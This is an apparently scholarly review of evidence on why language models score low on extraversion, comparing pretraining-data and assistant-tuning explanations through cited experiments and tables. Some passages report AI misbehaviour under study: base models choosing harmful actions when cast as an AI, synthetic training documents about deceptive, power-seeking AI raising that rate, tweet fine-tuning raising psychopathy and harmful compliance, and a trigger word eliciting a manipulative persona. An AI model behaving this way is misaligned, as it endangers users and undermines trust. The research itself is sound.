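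GPT-2's near-neutral score may be weak evidence about its corpus. The questionnaire has about as many quiet statements as outgoing ones, and GPT-2 often continued a statement by agreeing with it. Given "I don't talk a lot", for example, it wrote that it was "more of an introvert". A model that agrees with both kinds of statement scores near the middle, whatever text it was trained on. The gap between the free text and the questionnaire answers also shows that a corpus's average extraversion may be a poor guide to a model's test score.

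The classifier itself is a stronger reason for doubt. Encyclopedia articles have almost no personality, yet extraversion was the leading trait in WikiText-103. A sentence about when a bridge opened supports neither "extraversion" nor "introversion", so its score depends on which poorly fitting label the classifier rates slightly higher. Over millions of factual sentences, a small bias toward one word could look like a trait of the corpus. The labels affect other traits too. The opposite of openness was "closeness", which usually means intimacy rather than a closed mind, so extraversion may have ranked above openness more because of the labels than the text.

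The scores also depend on how much text the classifier is given at once. For GPT-2's questionnaire answers, scoring only the first sentence instead of the whole answer shifted the extraversion scores by a Wasserstein distance of 0.489, about ten times the distance between GPT-2's free text and its training data. The scale also has no human benchmark. A score above 3 means that the classifier scored "extraversion" above "introversion", but an average person's conversation might score higher.

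Karra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gives the general method some support. Zero-shot scores for people's written answers correlated positively with the same people's questionnaire results on each trait, which suggests that such a classifier can tell more extraverted writers from less extraverted ones, at least when they are writing about themselves. A claim about a whole corpus also requires the midpoint to be in the right place, which the experiment does not show. Jayakumar and colleagues' classifier rated even an extraverted character as highly introverted, so two classifiers could easily give different results on whether the same corpus leans towards extraversion.

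Extraversion's ranking near the top of all four datasets is therefore only weak evidence against the corpus explanation. A better test would use the same classifier to score personal writing that a quality filter keeps and personal writing that it discards, in passages of similar length. A constant bias toward the word "extraversion" would affect both groups about equally, so any difference between their scores would show whether filtering removes the more sociable writing.

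## Experiments that change the training text

The fourth claim of the corpus explanation is that a model reflects any shortage of sociable text in its pretraining data. Researchers can test this by changing what a model trains on. Several experiments have changed extraversion scores this way, but none has varied only the amount of social text. In two of them, the scores moved towards the value random answers would give, which makes the change hard to interpret.

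### From a mix of authors to a score

Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of the people who wrote its corpus. Suppose that all of these people are either extraverts, who would average 4.0 on a questionnaire item, or introverts, who would average 2.4. (These values are invented.) If a share *w* of the model's answers resembles those of extraverts, its average is

4.0*w* + 2.4(1 − *w*) = 2.4 + 1.6*w*.

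An even mix of extraverts and introverts gives an extraversion score of 3.2. A mix with 21 per cent extraverts, the share among the Reddit users who had posted a Myers-Briggs type, gives 2.74. The model would score low even though it had learned accurately what both groups are like.

This is too simple, because *w* is not the share of authors who are extraverts. People who write more count for more, and so does text that resembles the prompt. A better formula is

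*w* / (1 − *w*) = *T* × *M*,

where *T* is the number of tokens by extraverts divided by the number by introverts, and *M* is how much more typical the prompt is of extraverts' writing than of introverts'. If the 21 per cent who are extraverts each write twice as much as the introverts, *T* is 0.53, and with *M* at 1 the score rises from 2.74 to 2.96. If the questionnaire item reads like a post in a personality forum, and such posts are three times as typical of introverts, the score falls to 2.64. If it reads like a dating profile, and these are three times as typical of extraverts, the score rises to 3.38. One corpus can therefore produce a low or a high score, depending on which part of it the test resembles.

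The way researchers turn a model's probabilities into answers could also turn a moderate skew in the training text into an extreme score. If extraverts usually answer 4 and introverts usually answer 2, a model with 21 per cent extraverts in its mix will give the answer 2 the highest probability. Researchers who sample many answers will get some 4s, but those who always take the most probable answer will get only 2s. This may be why GPT-4o's average fell almost to zero when Ferreira and colleagues lowered the temperature.

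*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) shows how strongly a prompt can change a model's answers to a personality test. The model had learned a made-up word in training. When the researchers put that word in its instructions, it answered the test like a callous and manipulative character. It also became more extraverted and neurotic, and less agreeable and conscientious, in all five versions they tested. Adding the word didn't change the model's parameters, so it must have changed which of the things the model had learned shaped its answers.

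### Further training on books, papers and code

Continued pretraining is the way to change a model's training text that takes the least compute. Researchers take a finished model and train it to predict the next token in new text. *Experiences Build Characters* is the fullest study of this kind to measure extraversion. The researchers started with the base model Llama-3-8B and 12 parts of the Pile, leaving out parts with known copyright problems. GPT-5 suggested combinations of these parts to suit characters such as a legal analyst or a business adviser, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. This gave 11 training mixes of about 69 million tokens each, which is the size of the smallest part. Each mix is roughly a thousandth of 1 per cent of the size of a full corpus such as Olmo 3's main mix.

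The researchers then gave each of the 11 variants the Machine Personality Inventory, a multiple-choice test with 1,000 items scored from 1 to 5. They also measured the style of each mix, including the share of sentences that are commands, in a sample of 200,000 tokens.

| Text used for further training | Commands (per cent of sentences) | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama-3-8B) | – | 3.33 |
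| Old books from Project Gutenberg | 2.4 | 3.16 |
| Medical papers, Wikipedia | 0.9 | 3.16 |
| Medical papers, grant abstracts | 0.8 | 3.13 |
| Enron emails, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | 6.1 | 3.10 |
| Science preprints, philosophy papers, grant abstracts | 3.8 | 3.06 |
| Philosophy papers, court opinions | 2.5 | 3.02 |
| Science preprints, mathematics | 12.1 | 2.99 |
| Court opinions | 4.2 | 2.96 |
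| Old books, Wikipedia | 0.8 | 2.93 |
| Stack Exchange, GitHub | 5.2 | 2.91 |
| Hacker News, GitHub | 4.6 | 2.91 |

Extraversion fell in every variant. This seems to support the training-text explanation, since most of the text is impersonal and very little of it describes people enjoying each other's company.

However, the variants averaged 3.03 on extraversion, and a model that picked its answers at random would average 3.0. Averaged over the variants, all five traits ended nearer to 3 than they began, and extraversion, which started furthest from 3, fell the most. Further training may simply have made the model worse at taking the test. It also lowered the model's accuracy on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, from 53 per cent to between 46 and 52 per cent. But the loss of accuracy does not track extraversion closely, because the variant that lost the most, trained on medical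 papers and Wikipedia, had the joint-highest extraversion score.

The differences between variants are also about as large as chance would produce. Random answers from 1 to 5 have an SD of 1.41. If the inventory has about 200 items per trait, the average of 200 random answers will vary from one test to the next with an SD of

1.41 / √200 ≈ 0.10.

The 11 extraversion scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the ranking of the variants on this trait may be due to chance. The answers weren't random on every trait, since the variant trained on medical papers and Wikipedia scored 3.46 on conscientiousness, far higher than random answers would plausibly produce.

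The ranking doesn't follow how social the text is, either. Project Gutenberg's books alone, which include novels, tied with the mix of medical papers and Wikipedia for the highest score, 3.16, but the books with Wikipedia scored only 2.93. The researchers chose no mix for its social content, and their copyright filter removed OpenSubtitles, the Pile's film and television dialogue. They also didn't train a control variant on ordinary mixed text for the same time, which would have shown how much of the fall came from further training itself.

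The researchers' own figures do not support their claim that the style of the text affects the model's personality, with commands raising extraversion. Across the 11 variants, the share of commands has a correlation of −0.32 with extraversion, so variants trained on more commands were, if anything, slightly less extraverted. Without the mathematics mix, which has by far the most commands, the correlation is −0.37. With so few variants, neither figure differs reliably from zero. The figures also do not support the second hypothesis, that impersonal text lowers extraversion. The researchers' index of impersonal writing compares how often "it" and "they" appear with how often "I", "we" and "you" do. Its correlation with extraversion is +0.08, but it should be negative if the hypothesis is right.

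The researchers acknowledge that the mathematics variant is an exception, and say the cooperative "we" of mathematical writing made the model agreeable instead. They attribute the low extraversion of the variant trained on Stack Exchange and GitHub to the corrective tone of technical forums. Both explanations are plausible, but with five measures of style and 11 variants, it is easy to find an explanation for each exception after seeing the result. The researchers also acknowledge that they used only one base model.

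An earlier experiment found no consistent effect on extraversion. Pan and Zeng (2023), in *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, trained two base models, Bloom and OpenLlama, on three kinds of Chinese text: about 400 million tokens of Wikipedia, the same amount of questions and answers, and about 50 million tokens of exam problems. They then gave each model a 93-question Myers-Briggs test and recorded whichever of two answers the model assigned the higher probability. The table shows how many of the 21 questions about extraversion and introversion received the extraverted answer.

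| Model | Before | After Wikipedia | After questions and answers | After exam problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| OpenLlama | 10 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

Training on Wikipedia moved the models' extraversion scores in opposite directions, and so did training on the questions and answers, even though these included advice about love and relationships. A change of one to three answers out of 21 is well within chance. Pan and Zeng suggest that Wikipedia text may be unable to change this trait, but they saw clearer effects on the thinking–feeling and judging–perceiving scales. Their test was probably too short and crude to detect a small change in extraversion, so the results neither support nor rule out one.

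### Further training on tweets

Short, informal posts are much closer to everyday social life than patents or medical papers. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained the post-trained version of Llama-3-8B on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets to see whether trivial content would harm it. They compared "junk" tweets with control tweets, and defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk tweets were short and very popular, while control tweets were long and had no likes, replies or reposts. Under the second, GPT-4o mini judged the quality of the content. They then trained each resulting model on 5,000 examples of instructions and replies, and did the same with the original model to keep the comparison fair.

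The personality test was TRAIT, the source of the question about a show on the night before a deadline. It offers four replies to each situation, two of which show a high level of the trait, and the score is the percentage of high replies. The original model scored 26.4 on extraversion. After training on tweets, it scored higher in every mix:

| Share of junk tweets | Junk defined by length and popularity | Junk defined by quality |
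|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 54.1 | 46.4 |
| 80 per cent | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| 50 per cent | 38.5 | 38.6 |
| 20 per cent | 44.5 | 40.8 |
| 0 per cent | 44.3 | 40.0 |

This is the clearest case of ordinary text raising extraversion, and it took very little text. It fits the idea that a model becomes more sociable when it is trained on more of what people say to one another. But even the control tweets raised the score by 14 to 18 points, so most of the effect came from something that all the mixes shared. The increase doesn't grow steadily with the share of junk. Under the first definition of junk, an even mix of junk and control tweets raised extraversion less than either one alone.

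Random answers on TRAIT would average 50, because half of the replies count as high. Extraversion again moved towards 50, this time from below. Random answering can't be the whole explanation, since conscientiousness stayed close to its original 89.2 in every mix. A better alternative is that training on tweets weakened the effects of the model's training as an assistant. Its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to between 9.3 and 75.7, and it complied with harmful instructions more often, even after training on control tweets. If assistant training had lowered extraversion, weakening its effects would raise extraversion whatever the new text was about. Xing and colleagues had no group trained on unsociable text of the same length and informality, such as short posts about solitary hobbies, so they cannot tell whether extraversion rose because of the tweets' content or because the effects of assistant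 training weakened.

### Text written to show a trait

Li and colleagues changed the training text much more deliberately. They began with about 846,000 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' Big Five results, and trained a separate "expert" model for each trait to write like people who were high or low on it. They then took 10,000 social scenes from an existing dataset and had a general model write a reply in each one, adding the expert's scores for each possible next token to the general model's own. With the extraversion expert, this made the reply sound more or less extraverted. Repeating this for both levels of all five traits gave 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 of them for extraversion.

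When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained version of Llama-3-70B on the dialogues, it scored 5.0 for extraversion on the Big Five Inventory with the high dialogues and 1.2 with the low ones. Preference tuning on pairs of high and low replies gave 5.0 and 1.0. Persona prompts alone produced similar scores, so training added little for this model. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, prompting for low extraversion gave a lower score (1.9) than either training method did (2.7 and 2.5).

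These results overstate the effect of the training text, because Li and colleagues also told the trained models which trait and level to show during the test. A model might have scored 1.2 partly because it was trained on quiet dialogues and partly because it was told to be quiet. To show a change in the default score, the experiment would need to test the models without that instruction.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, ran such a test for a different trait. They used preference tuning to push four models towards either the "thinking" or the "feeling" side of the Myers-Briggs test, then gave them a questionnaire without any personality instructions. The models trained towards feeling chose 54 to 83 per cent of the feeling answers, while those trained towards thinking chose 30 to 41 per cent. Training on text that shows a trait can therefore change a model's default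 answers, at least when the text consists of pairs of replies chosen for that purpose. Extraversion may well behave the same way.

One of Li and colleagues' checks is more relevant to pretraining than the questionnaire scores. They trained a classifier on the Facebook posts and applied it to new posts by the experts. Its labels matched the intended level of extraversion for 80 per cent of these posts, compared with 56 per cent when GPT-4o mini wrote the posts from a description of the trait. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. Next-token training on people's posts seems to have conveyed differences in style that were missing when the model had only a description.

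There is some reason to doubt the classifier, however. It identified the level of extraversion correctly for 93.4 per cent of real posts it hadn't been trained on. Schwartz and colleagues had far more text from each Facebook user, yet their predictions had a correlation of only 0.38 with extraversion. A single post seems unlikely to reveal so much more, so the labels or the choice of posts probably made the task artificially easy. Even if the 80 per cent figure is right, it shows only that a model can learn to sound extraverted from posts labelled as extraverted. In pretraining, the posts have no labels, and the model has to infer from context whom it should sound like.

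### Pretraining with one kind of text changed

Training models from scratch with one kind of text added or removed is a stronger test than further training, which leaves the original corpus in place. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining*, to find out whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make models behave dangerously. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added about 1 per cent of synthetic documents to the ordinary text, showing AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

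The researchers then described situations to the base models, told them that they were an AI, and offered a good and a bad action. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad one 45 per cent of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31 per cent, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9 per cent. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 per cent. The documents about well-behaved AI also worked in situations that none of the synthetic documents had covered, lowering bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent. Documents making up about 1 per cent of the training text were therefore enough to change a base model's behaviour considerably, which makes the fourth claim of the corpus explanation more plausible in general.

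Tice and colleagues also tested the same models on TRAIT and found "minimal differences" in the Big Five. The documents changed the models' predictions about what an AI would do when the stakes are high, but not about how sociable it would be. This is unsurprising, since the documents were about deception and power, not socializing. Still, it suggests that text has a fairly narrow effect. A corpus that lacks accounts of dinners might make a model worse at predicting what happens at dinners without changing its answers about itself.

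The filtered model's Big Five scores were closer to chance than those of the other models. Tice and colleagues think it had learned too little about AI systems to make firm predictions about them. If so, a model that answers as an AI may draw mainly on text about AI, very little of which portrays an AI as outgoing. The training text could then produce a low extraversion score even if it contained plenty of sociable people. This explanation would compete with the corpus explanation, and Tice and colleagues' method could test it.

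Two findings matter for planning a similar study of extraversion. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training worked about as well as adding them throughout. Stories with a kind and reliable AI character had much less effect than documents that described AI behaviour directly. The researchers suggest this is because stories use many of their tokens for plot and scenery, although the direct documents also resembled the test questions more closely. If the same is true of text about people, a novel full of parties may affect a model's answers less than a short post in which someone explains why they love parties.

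### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach leaves the corpus alone and asks which documents made a model answer as it did. Influence functions estimate how much worse a model would predict a piece of text *q* if a training example *z* had been missing. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long, so researchers use the approximation

influence of *z* on *q* = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

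Here *L* is the model's prediction error, and ∇*L* describes how that error changes with each parameter. *H* describes how sharply the error curves as the parameters change. The influence is large when learning *z* changes the parameters in the same direction as learning *q*.

Researchers could, in principle, use influence functions to see whether the documents that most influenced a model's answer to "Am the life of the party" were party reports, personality forums or other questionnaires. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that this would work in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences had taught it and could check whether influence functions found them. The influential examples were relevant on average, but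 they did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the setting.

Extraversion would be even harder to study this way. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties found in specific sentences that a filter can pick out, but a lean towards introversion would come from small differences across millions of documents, none of which matters much alone. They also note that methods that remove one example at a time tend to miss the effects of groups. A list of influential documents might therefore contain many personality tests, because they share the question's wording, without helping to detect a shortage of social text.

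In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when traits appear in training, using 17 stages in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. At each stage they had the model continue descriptions of a character with some trait and of a character with the opposite trait, then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second case from that in the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes makes its text show more of the trait. The method worked for evil very early in training, but humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest effective differences appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining and still worked on the finished assistant.

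Moskvoretskii and colleagues believe that the order in which traits emerge reflects how common and how simple each trait is in the training text. They didn't study extraversion, but the Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, so someone could compare when sociable and reserved characters emerge. If sociable characters emerged much later, that would suggest they are scarce in the training text, unless sociability is just harder to portray. The comparison wouldn't show how often the finished model answers as a sociable character without being asked to.

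### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would train matched models that differ only in the social text they are trained on. This is hard because removing every page about friends and family would also remove informal language, first-person writing and much positive emotion, any of which might affect the score. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, offers a way to avoid this problem. The researchers took 1,625 everyday scenarios and had a model write each document in four versions, one for each of four imagined worlds. After quality checks, this gave four corpora of about 11 million words each, with the same scenarios and nearly the same average document length.

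For extraversion, the four versions could test the claim about what people write separately from the claim about who writes. For example, an account of a Saturday evening could describe dinner with friends or dinner alone, and its narrator could be outgoing or reserved. A fifth corpus of neutral text, equally long, would show how much extra training alone changes the score. None of these documents should contain questionnaire items or statements such as "I'm an introvert", because the models could learn the answers to the test directly from them. A separate pair of corpora could add such statements to test whether they affect the score more than accounts of daily life do.

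Each corpus would replace the same amount of ordinary text in otherwise identical training runs. The researchers would use several random starting points per corpus and at least two amounts of social text. They would test the base models, give them all the same post-training, and test them again. They would report ordinary and reverse-scored items separately to detect models that had started to agree with everything or answer at random. They would also score sociability and assertiveness separately, and include a test based on the models' ordinary writing.

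The corpus explanation predicts that models trained on text about company will be the most sociable, models trained on text about solitude the least, and models trained on neutral text in between, and that these differences will grow with the amount of text. If only the narrator's character mattered, the explanation would have to depend on who writes the text. If all five groups moved towards the middle of the scale, the content of the text would not be the cause.

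The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. Text about family, friends and relationships makes up 4.8 per cent of the cleaned web in Wettig and colleagues' count. Suppose that doubling this share raised a model's extraversion score by 0.05 points. If the effect grew in proportion, social text would have to make up about a third of the corpus to raise the score by 0.3 points. The model would have learned from the social text, as the fourth claim requires, but a realistic shortage of such text could not explain a large shortfall in extraversion.

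The experiment is affordable. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, including post-training, so training three models on each of the five corpora would cost about $525,000. Changing only the last 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens would reduce the total to around $50,000, if cost is proportional to tokens. Three models per corpus should be about enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points, assuming that the scores of otherwise identical models have a standard deviation of 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.08, the gap between GPT-5 and the human norm on the Big Five Inventory, would take about 25 models per corpus.

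A rougher version needs no new training. *DataDecide* (2025) is a public collection of models trained from scratch on 25 different data recipes, each in 14 configurations and from three random starting points. One recipe is the Dolma corpus and another is Dolma without Reddit. Others apply different quality filters. Researchers could measure the extraversion of these models' writing and check whether removing Reddit changes it by more than it varies between starting points. Removing Reddit changes the topics, style and authors together, so a difference would not show which of them was responsible. But if removing so much informal conversation made no difference, it would be unlikely that a subtler shortage of sociable text makes one.

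## The effect of instruction tuning and preference tuning

The main alternative to the corpus explanation is that developers introduce the low extraversion when they turn a base model into an assistant. According to this assistant-role explanation, a model learns plenty about sociable people in pretraining, but then learns to answer as a careful, task-centred character who often favours the quieter option. The best evidence comes from TRAIT, the scenario test on which tweets raised a model's extraversion. Assistants chose sociable actions much less often than base models did. A similar comparison using a questionnaire found no clear change.

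The two explanations concern different parts of the same gap:

assistant − human = (base model − human) + (assistant − base model).

The corpus explanation predicts that the first term on the right is negative, the assistant-role explanation predicts that the second term is negative, and both explanations could be true.

### How the two kinds of tuning work

In instruction tuning, the model still learns by predicting the next token, but usually only the reply to each request counts towards its error:

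error = −Σ log *p*(reply token | request, earlier reply tokens).

The model learns the style of the replies it is trained on as well as their content. If those replies are more sober than what the base model would have written, the model becomes more sober.

Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reduces

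−log σ(β [log(*p*(*A*) / *p*₀(*A*)) − log(*p*(*B*) / *p*₀(*B*))]).

*A* is the preferred reply, *B* the rejected one, *p* the model in training and *p*₀ the model before this stage. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds. The method makes *A* more likely relative to *B*. If the preferred and rejected replies sound equally outgoing, this is unlikely to change the model's extraversion much.

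### Why an assistant might recommend the quieter option

In one TRAIT item, someone goes for walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. They ask what to do. The two replies that count as extraverted are to keep the social walks or to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. The other two are to start walking alone or to take up a quiet, solitary hobby.

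The person asking for advice has said that they want peace, so a good adviser, even one who enjoys parties, might suggest walking alone. In the item about a show on the night before a deadline, the sociable choice conflicts with a responsibility. An assistant that has learned to respect people's goals and obligations will tend to get lower extraversion scores on such items, even if it would recommend company when there was no such conflict.

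Respect for the person's goals would also explain why assistants scored higher than base models on conscientiousness. Researchers could test this idea by adding scenarios to TRAIT in which socializing doesn't interfere with those goals, such as a free evening with no plans. If assistants still chose the quieter option, respect for the person's goals would not be the reason.

### TRAIT scores before and after tuning

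*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduces TRAIT, a personality test with 8,000 items covering eight traits. GPT-4 expanded 71 questionnaire items into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, then wrote five scenarios for each. Five assistants, including GPT-4, averaged 32.8 out of 100 on extraversion, while four base models averaged 46.9. The assistants scored higher than the base models on agreeableness (78.3 against 66.7) and conscientiousness (91.0 against 81.7).

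The two groups contained different models, so matched pairs make a fairer comparison. The paper's appendix gives scores for several pairs, each tested with three wordings of the instructions. The table shows each average across the three wordings.

| Base model | Base score | Assistant version | Assistant score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 55.1 | Tulu 2, instruction tuning only | 35.3 | −19.8 |
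| Llama-2-7B | 55.1 | Llama 2 Chat | 47.2 | −7.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4 | Llama 3 Instruct | 34.6 | −13.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 55.0 | Gemma Instruct | 42.1 | −12.9 |
| OLMo-7B | 56.1 | OLMo Instruct | 44.5 | −11.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.3 | Mistral Instruct | 31.7 | −9.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.3 | Mistral, instruction tuning only | 35.3 | −6.0 |

Extraversion fell in every pair. In the Tulu 2 models, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama-2-7B, it fell during instruction tuning. With the wording from the main comparison, instruction tuning lowered the score by 22.9 points, and preference tuning then raised it by 1.6. Instruction tuning also lowered the score with the other two wordings, by 25.2 and 11.5 points, so only the size of the drop is uncertain. Preference tuning made almost no difference to the Mistral model either, which averaged 35.3 before it and 35.2 after.

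Guessing could account for some of the fall. A model that picked replies at random would score 50, and base models are worse at following a multiple-choice format. OLMo-7B scored between 40 and 61 on all eight traits, as if it were mostly guessing. Suppose that base models really had the same preferences as assistants, but guessed on a share *g* of the questions. Their score would be

50*g* + *S*(1 − *g*),

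where *S* is the assistants' score. The conscientiousness scores give a *g* of 0.23, which predicts an extraversion score of 36.7 for the base models. The agreeableness scores give 0.41, which predicts 39.9. The actual figure was 46.9, so guessing explains between a quarter and a half of the 14-point difference. It explains even less if tuning genuinely raised the other two traits.

The rest looks like a real effect of tuning, but TRAIT can't show that assistants are less extraverted than people, because it has no human norm. Two psychologists checked 200 of the replies and agreed with the intended high or low label for 97.5 per cent of them. This confirms what the replies express, but not how often people would choose them. If most people would tell the walker to go alone, a score of 32.8 could be normal. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

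### The balance of the instruction data

The TRAIT researchers then looked for the cause in the tuning data. They trained a classifier on their own test items to decide which of the eight traits a text mainly shows, and whether it shows a high or low level. For each trait, they calculated

balance = percentage of texts classed as high − percentage classed as low.

For preference data, they subtracted the balance of the rejected replies from that of the preferred ones. This fits how the two methods work, since instruction tuning imitates replies and preference tuning learns from the difference between preferred and rejected replies.

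The instruction data for Tulu 2 had an extraversion balance of −1.56, meaning that about 16 more texts per 1,000 showed low extraversion than high. The preference data had a balance of almost exactly zero. Extraversion fell sharply after instruction tuning and barely changed after preference tuning, as one would expect if the data were responsible. For seven of the eight traits, the balance of the instruction data had the same sign as the change in the score.

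The size of the imbalance predicted the change in score much less well. Openness had a balance of −31.1 but fell by only 8.2 points, while psychopathy had a balance of −0.26 and fell by 49.8. Averaging over several models and datasets, the researchers report a correlation of 0.79 between balance and change in score, but they excluded openness as an outlier. With openness included, the correlation calculated from their figures is only about 0.19.

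The classifier may also have caused some of the imbalance. On unfamiliar questionnaire items, it identified the level correctly more than 90 per cent of the time but the trait only about 65 per cent. Much instruction data consists of factual answers, mathematics and code, which express little personality. The very large figure for openness suggests that the classifier labelled a lot of routine text as unimaginative, and it could have labelled some as introverted for the same reason.

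Even a correct balance would not be enough to tell whether instruction tuning lowers extraversion. It does so only if the replies are less extraverted than what the base model would have written. Researchers could check this by applying the classifier to text from the base model.

If the researchers are right, models score low on extraversion because sociable text is scarce in the examples developers selected to show how an assistant should reply, not because it is scarce in web text, as the corpus explanation holds. Adding ordinary accounts of social life to the pretraining corpus might then do little to raise the score, whereas adding livelier replies to the instruction data could raise it directly.

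### A questionnaire that found no change

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave the Big Five Inventory to six base models and their assistant versions. They used three prompts, three temperatures and three runs for each combination, so each model answered every item 27 times. They then used a regression to predict whether a set of scores came from an assistant:

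log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + β₁*z*₁ + … + β₆*z*₆.

*P* is the probability that the scores came from an assistant, and each *z* is a standardised score on one of the Big Five traits or on self-regulation. Higher openness (β = 1.48), higher agreeableness (β = 0.74) and lower neuroticism (β = −1.20) predicted that the scores came from an assistant, but extraversion did not (β = −0.12, *p* = .739).

This is weaker evidence of no change than it seems. The coefficient compares sets of scores that match on the other five measures, so it doesn't measure the difference between the average assistant and the average base model. If extraversion and openness tend to rise and fall together, the openness coefficient can absorb part of a change in extraversion. The estimate is also imprecise. A *p*-value of .739 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.83 to 0.59, which is consistent with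 a moderate fall or rise. However, Han and colleagues' summary of the average scores doesn't list extraversion among the differences either.

They did find that assistants' extraversion scores varied much less than base models' (*p* < .001), and that variability fell by an average of 40 per cent across the Big Five. Instruction tuning could therefore remove both very outgoing and very quiet answers without changing the average. That would help explain why simulated people are often too similar, but not why they would be too introverted.

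The choice of models is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree, since both tested Llama-3-8B, its assistant version and Mistral-7B. The statistics may explain part of it. The type of test probably matters more, because the studies also disagree about openness, which rose with tuning on the questionnaire and fell on TRAIT. Similarly, GPT-3.5 rated itself well above the human norm for extraversion on the Big Five Inventory, but scored only 37.6 out of 100 on TRAIT, where it recommended the quieter option nearly two-thirds of the time. Such gaps between self-description and behaviour are common in language models.

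A third kind of test measures how much attention models pay to relationships when the task doesn't require it. In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) observed how much effort small models put into this without instruction and called the result "Sociality". It hardly differed between one Llama 3.1 base model and its assistant version, though Jeong treats this single pair only as a reason for further study. The measure may also reflect agreeableness more than sociability.

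These studies indicate that instruction tuning makes models less likely to recommend sociable actions, at least when those actions compete with something else. There is no good evidence that it makes models describe themselves as less outgoing or show less interest in the person they are talking to.

### Assistants as models of people

Tuning could also lower extraversion by making models less like people in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this with Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They gave models the transcript of each session and measured how well they predicted every response, using

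average error = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(response that the person gave).

A model that always gave a probability of 0.5 to what the person did would have an error of 0.69, and one that always gave 0.25 would have an error of 1.39.

Assistants predicted people's responses worse than their base models did in nearly every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 SDs for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, but it has grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 SDs in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Results from 2024 may therefore understate the effect of tuning on current models.

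One possible reason is that assistants assign too much probability to their most likely responses and miss the randomness in human behaviour. Binz and colleagues checked whether the most likely responses were still correct. Assistants were less accurate by this measure too, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

None of this shows that assistants underestimate sociability. The newly added experiments cover learning, risky choices, word meanings, economic games and similar topics, and no personality test is listed among them. Questionnaire answers are only background information about participants. A model could get worse at predicting these experiments while becoming more extraverted, less extraverted or neither.

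The study also shows that further training doesn't have to make models less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than its base model did, by 0.28 SDs. The effect of further training depends on whether the examples show what people do or what a good assistant should say.

GPT-4o scored much lower on extraversion when answering as the Spanish students than when answering as itself. This is hard to explain by the assistant role, because if the assistant's restraint lowered the score, the model should have scored lowest as itself. Tuning could still be responsible if it made the model write more stereotyped or more studious characters. Researchers could test this by having a base model and its assistant version write biographies for the same list of students, then scoring both sets.

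### Where the assistant's character comes from

Post-training builds the assistant on what the model has already learned. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models playing hundreds of characters and of the same models answering normally. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for normal answers to get a direction that represents being the assistant. In some models, traits such as "calm" and "methodical" lay towards the assistant's end of this direction, while "flippant", "impulsive" and "dramatic" lay towards the other end.

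Lu and colleagues then added this direction to the activity of two base models as they completed sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models described friendlier, kinder and more helpful people. Gemma 2 27B also used words such as "energetic" and "outgoing" less often, but the researchers do not report this change among the main effects for Llama 3.1 70B. When the sentence was about the speaker's job, both models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and similar professionals.

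In at least one model, then, the character that becomes the assistant was already less extraverted before any tuning. Pretraining supplied that character, and post-training may select it. This combines the two explanations, but it makes the corpus's portrayal of assistant-like roles the relevant evidence. A model trained on many accounts of lively parties could still learn that consultants are calm and measured.

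The assistant also has some sociable traits, however. In Llama 3.3 70B, hermits were among the characters least like it. In Gemma, one of the main ways characters differed was on a range from solitary roles, such as archaeologist and composer, to roles that involve dealing with people, such as "assistant" and "tutor". The evidence suggests the assistant is like a person who works calmly with others all day, which could mean it is low in energy and excitement-seeking more than in sociability.

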